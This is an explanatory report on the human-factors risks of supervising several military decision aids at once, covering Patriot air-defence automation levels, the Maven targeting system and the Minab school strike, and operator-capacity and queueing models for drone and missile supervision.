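# Military decision aids: the risks of working with many automated systems at once

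## What military decision aids do

A military decision aid gathers or analyses information, or recommends an action, while a person formally makes the decision. Examples include a radar console that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile, a collision alarm on a ship's bridge and an AI model that drafts plans for a headquarters. Service members often work with several aids at once, and their decisions include whom to shoot at, whom to rescue first and when to act in self-defence.

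Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring automated systems instead of doing the task by hand. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe it as a loop in which a person reads a computer's feedback and gives it commands from time to time, while the computer does the continuous work through its own sensors and machinery.

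People in very different military jobs use decision aids. A watch officer in a warship's operations room decides which radar contacts deserve attention. Targeting staff sift imagery and reports with software such as the Maven Smart System, a US platform that puts many data feeds on one screen. Drone operators leave much of the flying to an autopilot and watch the video, while pilots get threat warnings and steering cues. Bridge crews have electronic charts and collision alarms. A medic may have a monitor that warns when a casualty is getting worse, or software that suggests who should leave on the first helicopter.

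### One aircraft, four stages

Air defence shows the parts of such a decision more clearly than most military work, because a machine can help at every step and the steps come in a fairly fixed order. Suppose a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, is protecting an airfield. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student analysis at MIT, describes the two most important people in the battery. A tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant helps with the identification and fires the missile. In this example, their radar detects a fast object heading for the runway.

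Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can help at four stages of a task like this: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. Patriot, for instance, has separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic).

Gathering starts when the radar detects an object and the battery's computer opens a track, which is the combat system's record of that object's position, movement, number and identity. The identity is unknown at first, and two other systems help to establish it. IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is equipment that queries an aircraft electronically and reads its coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is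 an enemy, because its equipment may be broken or switched off, or it may be a civilian aircraft without military codes. The data link is a radio network, such as Link 16, through which ships, aircraft and ground units share tracks and positions. It may show that another unit has followed the object since it took off from a friendly base. If the IFF query brings no answer, Bertuccelli notes, the crew can check the track's flight history or turn to outside sources such as AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large surveillance radar, if these are working. People do little of the gathering themselves and mostly watch for missing information.

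Analysis turns the tracks into a labelled picture. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a 1997 US Army field manual, Patriot's programs evaluate all the track data to determine which targets are hostile and threatening, and in what order to engage them. On the consoles that Bertuccelli studied, friendly tracks showed in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red, and the officer had to judge whether the colour was right.

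Software handles some parts of that judgement better than others. *TEWA decision support*, a review of software for threat evaluation and weapon assignment, separates a target's capability from its intent. Capability is fairly easy to assess from such things as the size of the formation, its distance from the defended site and the weapons it carries. Intent is often subjective, and the software has to infer it from clues such as speed. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes between newer AI aids' predictions based on physical laws and their predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. For example, software can calculate where an aircraft will be in thirty seconds but has no comparable way to calculate whether its pilot means to attack or to land.

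To judge that, the officer needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out three levels in 1995. Perception is seeing the track, its speed and the missing IFF reply. Comprehension is realising that the object is flying down the corridor friendly jets use to come home. Projection is expecting it to slow down and line up with the runway within a minute or so, and knowing that a steep dive would mean something else. The officer can have all these facts on a screen without putting them together. Cummings and colleagues report that, after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Army admitted that operators commonly lose situation awareness of air tracks.

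The label can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning with no real threat behind it, as when the software marks a returning friendly jet as hostile. A miss is a failure to warn of a real threat, such as an incoming missile. One known source of false alarms in Patriot is "ghosting", in which false targets appear on the screen when other Patriot batteries operate nearby. In 2018, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still listed mitigating false tracks among the aims of a Patriot upgrade.

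The two errors are not equally harmful. Bertuccelli estimated that a missile that gets through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. On those numbers alone, a crew should accept a great many false alarms to avoid one miss. But the second figure fits a fighter or a bomber, and is far too low for an airliner like the one the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down by mistake in 1988.

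At the third stage, the software recommends which track to engage first, and the officer can accept, wait or choose differently. Designers must decide how far the software should narrow the choice, and Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale for this in 1978. It runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it also carries out the recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time, and from level 7 upwards it acts first and reports afterwards, if at all.

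Users do not always want more help. Cummings and colleagues describe a comparison of two displays for matching missiles to missions, one at level 2 and the other at level 3. In the preliminary results, military users generally agreed that the level 2 display gave them too much work. The level 3 display used a search algorithm to cut down the options, but it did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

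The first display raised workload, which is how much of a person's attention and time the current tasks take up. A single track takes little of the officer's attention on a quiet evening, but during a raid the officer must also follow a dozen others and listen to voices on the radio. Higher levels of automation generally reduce workload in routine operations, but Cummings and colleagues write that when the level is too high, people can lose their skill at the task, their situation awareness, and the ability to diagnose a failure quickly and take over by hand.

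The last step is the action. Patriot's software selects the launcher and sends the missile its launch data, including its first turn. Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds for this. The crew's only remaining task is to press a button, and what happens if nobody presses it depends on the engagement mode.

### Consent and veto

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot waits for the operator to command each engagement, which researchers call management by consent. In automatic mode, it engages unless the operator overrides it, which they call management by exception. These modes are levels 5 and 6 on the scale, but they have very different results when the crew does nothing. If an officer is distracted, unsure or busy with another track, Patriot will let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, and in automatic mode it will shoot down a friendly aircraft that it has misidentified as a threat.

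The short time available weakens the veto. Cummings and colleagues estimate that there are about 15 seconds to reject an automatic Patriot engagement, which they argue is too short to rule out a false target and also check through another channel whether the aircraft is friendly. Bertuccelli's timeline gives the officer between 10 and 60 seconds just to verify and identify the target. Both are rough figures from two decades ago, but if they are roughly right, the time to veto will often run out before the officer has identified the target.

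Crews still had reasons to use automatic mode. According to Bertuccelli, an Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile, flies for three to four minutes. His figures for each step add up to 50 to 100 seconds of that time for a crew working by consent to detect and identify the missile and prepare to launch, and the interceptor then needs time to reach it.

### Where an aid ends and a weapon begins

A military decision aid leaves the choice of target to a person. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. Under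 the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Read literally, this distinction seems to move a Patriot battery from one category to the other when somebody switches it out of semi-automatic mode. Equipment that could act alone can also be kept under human control by choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of defence company Anduril's Altius drones. They can execute an entire mission without help, yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to make the final decision on each engagement.

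US policy does not require a human to make that final call, although Pentagon officials and others often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Its 2012 version expressly allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. (A saturation attack sends more missiles or aircraft at once than the defenders can handle one by one.) In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

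The distinction between aid and weapon matters most when the person has time to think. With a few seconds left, an officer who approves a launch and an officer who fails to stop one are in nearly the same position. Nearly everything they know about the track comes from the battery's own systems, which have already picked the target and coloured it red, and there is no time to ask anyone else. If the system needs the officer's consent to fire, the officer still formally makes the decision, but it is doubtful how much judgement can go into it. Crews at sea face the same time pressure. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes how the growing speed, manoeuvrability and accuracy of anti-ship missiles can leave watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, confused about the identity of tracks or unable to communicate and react in time.

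Keeping a person in control of weapon release may still have a benefit apart from the quality of the decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and tracking error was lower in both automated conditions than under manual control. The paper concludes that pilots should keep the final release. However, the monitoring result is about alertness and does not show that people would refuse a wrong target when the software presents one.

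### Several aids at once

The officer at the airfield already depends on more than one system, since the radar software, the IFF and the data link each contribute to what is known about the track. If the officer also had a feed from early-warning sensors and an AI model that suggests how to share targets among batteries, each might be a good aid, but the officer would have no more attention to divide among them. While the officer spent a minute working out why the AI model had moved a track up its list, nobody would be checking the IFF.

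Errors also combine in ways that testing each aid separately does not reveal. If the object is a ghost and the battery's track goes out over the data link, a neighbouring crew receives it as a report from another unit and may take it for independent confirmation of something faint on their own screen. Agreement between two aids adds little evidence if both draw on the same radar. When aids disagree, as when the IFF query brings no reply but the data link shows a friend, the officer has to decide within seconds which to trust.

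That choice depends partly on the crew's experience with each system. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on an aid as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. With several aids, the crew needs a separate estimate of each one's accuracy, but experience with one aid can affect trust in another. A crew that has seen ghosts all week may begin to doubt the IFF as well, even though the IFF had no part in producing them. A long run of correct IFF replies may also make the crew readier to accept a hostile label that the software assigned without receiving a reply.

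## Why one person now works with many systems

Armed forces have added automated systems over the years, usually to solve a real problem. Five come up repeatedly: faster missiles, more sensor data than staff can read, smaller crews, cheap drones, and the wish to connect all units to each other.

A faster missile leaves defenders less time, so they want to detect it earlier, which often means using someone else's radar. DOT&E's list of recent US missile defence results includes a simulated engagement in which Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system, detected and tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic missile (one that flies faster than five times the speed of sound). Such a missile can change course, so a crew cannot work out early where it will land and then turn to something else. The list also includes a long-range radar that sent its data to a shared command network. A crew that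 gets its first warning this way gains time but depends on a distant radar and a network as well as its own equipment.

Sensors have also multiplied faster than the people who review what they collect. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS it estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, though not every image needs review. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military, has a similar problem. Defense One (2025) quotes an NGA fact sheet on "the near tripling" of the data coming to its analysts. Increasingly, software goes through the imagery first and the analyst checks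 what it found.

Armed forces also want to do the same work with fewer people. Defense Daily reports that US Air Force staff on two drone programmes hope to use autonomy "to reduce the number of humans on the loop", meaning people who watch an automated system and can step in. If one operator replaces three, that operator may have to watch all the screens and alarms that the three used to watch.

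Cheap drones add to this. Under its Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon wants over 200,000 one-way attack drones in service by 2027. The first order is for 30,000 at about $5,000 apiece, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. At that price, trained pilots become scarcer than drones. An army that needs one pilot per drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots available, so it has a strong reason to let one person direct several.

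Finally, commanders want all these sensors and weapons to share data. The Pentagon calls this ambition Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which CSIS describes as a set of connected capabilities rather than a single system. NATO has similar aims. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that it bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in only six months, partly so that allied forces could share feeds from drones and other systems. Each unit that joins such a network sends more data to people who already had plenty.

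### From a video feed to a proposed strike

The Maven Smart System is meant to deal with most of these pressures at once. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by labelling drone footage. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the software. Most public descriptions of Maven come from Palantir's demonstrations and documents or from officials who favour it, so they mainly show how it works when everything goes well.

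Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a wood. The video is one of many feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. A computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures, puts a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst still has to confirm that the model has labelled the launcher correctly.

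Once somebody selects the launcher as a proposed target, Maven shows which aircraft and artillery are nearby and what they can do. A recommendation algorithm ranks the candidates, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software then sends the request up the chain of command for approval, a step that Probasco (2024) describes in *Building the Tech Coalition*, her CSET study of Maven's development. After approval, the user can order the strike, watch its effects through the same feeds and store the damage assessment without opening another program.

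A ranked list of weapons is roughly level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer offers a short list and the person chooses. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, based on conversations with the company, that an operator can approve a target and leave Palantir's software to connect the sensor to the weapon. That is more automated, closer to level 5. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

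A user with only one application open is still relying on several decision aids. One model finds objects, other software keeps the target list, an algorithm ranks the weapons and, in recent versions, a language model can suggest courses of action. If the first model mistakes a crane for a launcher, the weapon recommendation may still be sensible for a launcher.

### How widely the US military uses it

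Officials' figures suggest that the number of Maven users has grown rapidly, although they may not all count the same thing. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, confirmed that Maven had more than 20,000 active users (DefenseScoop, 2025). Tom's Hardware gave the same figure in March 2026, when it was already badly out of date. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

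Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that the 20,000 users in the starting figure reached NGA's Maven "through more than 35" tools belonging to the services and commands. Some of them may therefore have seen Maven's detections in other programs and never opened the Maven Smart System itself. Use may have increased fivefold in sixteen months, but comparing these two figures is not enough to show that it did.

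Much of the recent growth also has little to do with choosing targets. On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened Maven to every command in the US Marine Corps, including the reserves, on any applicable network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, notes that the old licence covered only specific commands and only the military's secret network. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before a training event in August. A Maven application had also replaced the Corps' manual process for situation reports, the regular updates that units send to headquarters. Other uses include supply chains and budgeting data, according to ExecutiveGov.

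The largest reported use in combat came in the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it calls ten times what was possible before. Terrill reports more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

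These numbers count targets struck, so they don't isolate Maven's contribution from other factors, such as how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had listed before the war. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports a narrower claim from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command. He said AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information quickly, while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

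### Did 20 people match 2,000?

Perhaps the best-known claim about Maven is that it let about 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from a 2024 study by Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, had matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had "roughly 20 people", while the Iraq cell had benefited from more than 2,000 staff. CSIS later repeated the comparison, and Tom's Hardware changed equal "performance" to comparable "targeting output", a more specific claim.

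The corps reached this level in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was working in a war. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, quoting none of them by name, and attended one development exercise. She studied how the Army and its suppliers built the software. She published no test data and did not specify the measure of performance that the two cells had in common, such as targets per hour or time per target.

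The two headcounts may not cover the same work either, because one is the size of a cell and the other is the staff that a cell drew on. Company engineers also worked beside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, teaching them the system and collecting complaints, and at least 21 companies helped develop it. It is unclear whether the count of 20 includes any of these companies' employees.

A large saving is still plausible, because much of the older work was finding and copying data. But the ratio of 100 to 1 comes from an exercise and from people close to the project, and no published measurement supports it. Another popular figure has changed as people repeated it. Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. By March 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.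 These are different claims, because software can produce recommendations at that rate even if nobody has time to judge them.

### One person, several aircraft

Pilots may soon supervise other aircraft much as targeting staff supervise software. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a research design from the German Aerospace Center in which a fighter pilot is responsible for four drones. Software monitors the mission through indicators such as risk and available resources. When an indicator leaves its set limits, the software calculates several new plans, and the pilot picks one or edits it by hand.

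In the full scenario, two such groups work with a helicopter, a swarm of drones under a ground station and an overall commander. Each has its own AI planner, and the planners exchange requests and constraints. A change that starts with the helicopter could reach the fighter pilot as a new plan for the four drones. To judge that plan, the pilot would need to know what had changed elsewhere. The whole arrangement depends on radio links that an enemy will try to jam.

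So far this is a mock-up, which German air force pilots assessed in a workshop. They wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible to keep their own workload down. They also wanted to give short standing instructions, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance. This makes sense for someone who is also flying a fighter, but it gives the pilot less reason to follow what each drone is doing. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues warn that controlling several drones could exceed human cognitive limits.

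The Pentagon is pursuing drone swarms through its Swarm Forge project, and ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon has selected 25 companies for one of the project's events. Ukrainian drone operators already depend on systems other than the aircraft they fly. Ukraine reported in 2026 that terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters, adds that US and Ukrainian officials explained the problem differently.

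### The military case

Maven's supporters have a strong argument, which starts with how bad the old methods were. In Afghanistan a few months after the September 11 attacks, Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who later led Project Maven, had a computer with Google Earth and Microsoft Office. Lawfare describes Excel tables of al-Qaeda targets and PowerPoint diagrams of the links between them. Later staffs had better tools but still carried data between them, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor told an interviewer in 2026 that people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

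Stanley describes a similar problem between finding a target and striking it. In March 2026 he said that staff had used eight or nine systems and that "humans were literally moving detections left and right". Each transfer took time, and somebody could mistype a coordinate. If software does the copying, there are fewer errors, and the launcher beside the wood is less likely to drive off before anyone can act. Staff could also spend the hours saved checking whether a target is lawful and correctly identified, which is probably the best argument for Maven from a civilian's point of view.

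Automation can also keep people out of danger. Uncrewed aircraft can fly the riskiest parts of a mission, and a headquarters of 20 people is easier to move and hide than one of 2,000. Soldiers also don't have to accept the software's output. When bad weather made one of Maven's algorithms less accurate, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it, and Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

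### Does merging the systems solve the problem?

In September 2026 Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This is an improvement for the people who had to switch between those systems, because they have fewer layouts to learn and less to remember when moving from one screen to the next.

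However, the Pentagon is still adding systems elsewhere. It has asked for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The Army is buying a separate command system, and in October 2026 the defence company Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. CSIS notes that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the military services were duplicating one another's work on connected command.

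Merging can also hide disagreement between sources. On the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that satellite images showed new walls between the school and the military compound by about 2017, and that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst's note was in a different system from the main database, which kept the old label.

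The right information existed but was in the wrong place. Merging would have brought the note into the same software as the database, but this would have helped only if the software also showed that the two disagreed. A map with one label for each site doesn't show such a conflict, which a person might notice when comparing two printouts.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies.

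CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon has not released the full investigation, so it is hard to tell whether the two accounts describe the same software. If CNN's sources are right, a better display would have made little difference, because the officials had already decided to skip the check.

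Besides hiding disagreement, a merged system lets one wrong entry spread further. A false label in the database can reach the map, the target list and the weapon recommendation without anyone retyping it. Copying by hand was slow and introduced its own mistakes, but it gave several people a reason to look at the entry.

The last problem is that everyone depends on the same software. Once Maven has replaced the eight separate systems, an outage can stop the search for targets, the choice of weapons and the routine reports together, and fewer people will remember how to do the work by hand. A failure in any one of the old systems could also break the chain, but staff still had the others and knew how to use them.

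A dispute with a supplier could have a similar effect. Maven's language functions have run on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms, and the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from products used in its work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to other models on classified networks. European governments have similar worries about Palantir, which supplies Maven. In April the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying the system. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government can enter a customer's system remotely and switch it off. Even if he is right, a headquarters could still lose the system to a software fault or a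 jammed network.

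## How many systems and recommendations one person can handle

Before an air force gives one pilot four drones, or a headquarters gives one analyst a long list of proposed targets, someone has to work out how many one person can handle. Researchers call this limit operator capacity, the number of systems one person can supervise before performance falls. Roboticists usually call it fan-out.

A simple estimate needs only two numbers. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right, which includes understanding the problem, deciding what to do and sending the command. Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 15 seconds to give one. During those 90 seconds the operator can deal with six other drones and then come back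 to the one they started with. The capacity is therefore seven:

capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7

Published estimates differ partly because neglect time and interaction time vary between systems. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) mention earlier simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. Someone who steers a drone by hand can hardly look away from it, so neglect time is close to zero and capacity is close to one. Capacity rises with a better autopilot, which lengthens neglect time, or a clearer screen, which shortens interaction time.

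An operator could handle seven drones only with perfect performance and perfect timing. Seven interactions of 15 seconds fill the whole 105-second cycle, so the operator never gets a break. Each drone would also have to need help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one.

### Time lost to waiting

Real drones do not take turns so neatly, and Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs anything. Both delays go below the line:

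capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction involves 15 seconds of waiting, the capacity falls from seven drones to 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4, though the same delay would hardly matter with one drone.

The formula treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This is accurate when the operator is idle because they missed a problem. It is less accurate when drones queue for attention, because the operator is doing useful work on one drone while another waits. The waiting drone is still performing badly, though, and Cummings and Mitchell count that against capacity. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many drones someone could control.

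To measure the delays, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were military officers or officer trainees, and none had operated drones in service. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. They used one of four decision aids, with three people on each:

- a table of targets and times
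- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and recommendations for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Problems that people had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the aid. The drop was 36 per cent even with automatic firing, which should have left the operator with much less to do.

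People who received recommendations had particular trouble in the harder session. They spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule, and following one recommendation sometimes created a conflict somewhere else. They also missed drones that needed help, and long queues formed towards the end. Only three people used each aid, so one or two unusual participants could have produced this result. But the same problem could plausibly affect any operator, because each recommendation adds one more thing to think about.

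### Why delays rise suddenly

The capacity formula uses a fixed waiting time, but in practice the wait depends on how busy the operator already is. Engineers study this with queueing models, which also describe shop tills and telephone exchanges. In one of the simplest, requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order. The time each request takes also varies at random around an average. The average wait before the person starts on a request is then:

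average wait = average handling time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

Suppose an operator receives a request every 30 seconds on average and takes an average of 20 seconds to handle each one. The operator is busy two thirds of the time and free one third, so the average wait is 20 × 2/3 ÷ 1/3, or 40 seconds. If requests arrive every 22 seconds instead, the operator is busy ten elevenths of the time and the average wait is 200 seconds.

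| Average time between requests | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 22 seconds | 91% | 200 seconds |
| 21 seconds | 95% | 400 seconds |

Going from one request every 30 seconds to one every 22 adds about a third to the operator's work but makes the average wait five times as long, increasing it from 40 seconds to 200. A queue forms when several requests arrive close together or one takes unusually long, and the operator can clear it only in spare time. That spare time averages ten seconds per request at 30-second intervals and drops to two at 22-second intervals. If every request took exactly 20 seconds, rather than 20 on average, the waits would be half as long, at 20 and 100 seconds, but would still increase fivefold.

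An operator who is coping well may therefore be close to overload. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, roughly the point at which the waits in the table start to climb. The match may be partly a coincidence, because overworked people also make mistakes that the queueing model leaves out. In the example with 90 seconds of neglect time, five drones would keep the operator busy for 75 seconds out of 105, or 71 per cent, so the 70 per cent rule allows four drones, or just about five, instead of seven.

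Combat violates most of the model's assumptions. Requests for help do not arrive independently, because one burst of jamming can leave ten drones needing it at once. If each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits three minutes even if the operator was idle beforehand. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one person faces this kind of pressure, supervising aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles with several enemies to attack at once.

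The model also assumes that requests can wait as long as necessary. In practice, a drone with a low battery may crash, or an incoming missile may strike, before the operator gets to it. Handling time also changes. People who see a queue building up may work faster by skipping checks, which keeps the queue short but makes their decisions worse.

The table can also overstate delays. Operators can take urgent requests out of order, which shortens the wait for those requests but lengthens it for the rest. Long queues also take time to build up, so a three-minute raid may be over before delays reach the averages in the table. The figures therefore can't predict how long a particular crew would take, but they do suggest that a test at a moderate workload is a poor guide to what happens when the work increases by a third.

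### Sixteen missiles

Cummings and Guerlain tested how many missiles one person could supervise. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel used two screens to supervise 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawks, cruise missiles whose newer versions can change target in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but when a new target appeared, participants had to choose a missile and redirect it.

Cummings and colleagues report that people handling 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those handling 8 or 12, whether new targets came every two minutes or every four. Air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond about 16 aircraft. Since the missile experiment tested only 8, 12 and 16, the limit for this task could be anywhere from 12 to 16. It would be a mistake to apply that limit to drones that need more attention, such as the four that Cummings and Mitchell's participants struggled with.

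Cummings and colleagues say that situation awareness also got worse with 16 missiles, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) reports no significant difference in awareness between workload levels in the same series of experiments. She suspected that this was partly because the questions used to measure awareness arrived as chat messages, which some participants could not ignore.

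### What interruptions cost

The questions included how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The experimenters repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles was their top priority and chat their lowest. Many still answered every message before dealing with an urgent new target.

Cummings counted people as fixated on chat if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. These people had lower overall scores for speed and accuracy. The correlation was about −0.29, so fixation accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Cummings had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. Difficulty with the task may also have led to the fixation, since someone who finds the missiles confusing may turn to an easy question in the chat.

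Still, there are good reasons to think interruptions do harm. A person who stops in the middle of a task has to remember where they were. Cummings cites research in which people became slower and less accurate when they switched tasks, and showed some of the same decline even when they only considered switching. She also describes a 1987 civil aviation accident in which air traffic control contacted a Northwest Airlines crew with a new clearance while they were going through a checklist. The crew never finished the list and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and the crash killed 154 passengers and crew.

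Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation time separately, so their interaction times include it. In a hypothetical case where each switch between drones adds five seconds to a 15-second interaction, the original estimate of seven drones falls to 90 ÷ 20 + 1, or 5.5. The effect on a busy queue is worse. An operator who gets a 20-second request every 22 seconds has two seconds to spare. If each interruption adds two seconds of remembering, the operator has no spare time and the backlog keeps growing.

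A chat message may contain the one fact that stops a mistaken attack. Ship crews used chat heavily during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because it was quick and left a record. Cummings cites experiments in which messages relevant to the current task disrupted people less than irrelevant ones, but an operator usually has to read a message to know whether it is relevant.

### Directing a swarm as a group

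DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried having one person direct a swarm of 100 robots in a programme called OFFSET, which sent small drones and ground robots into mock towns at US Army training sites. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one team's swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles. One person, the swarm commander, directed them through a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Printed tags stood for enemies, bombs and civilians.

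Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with "Yes!" They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor data such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

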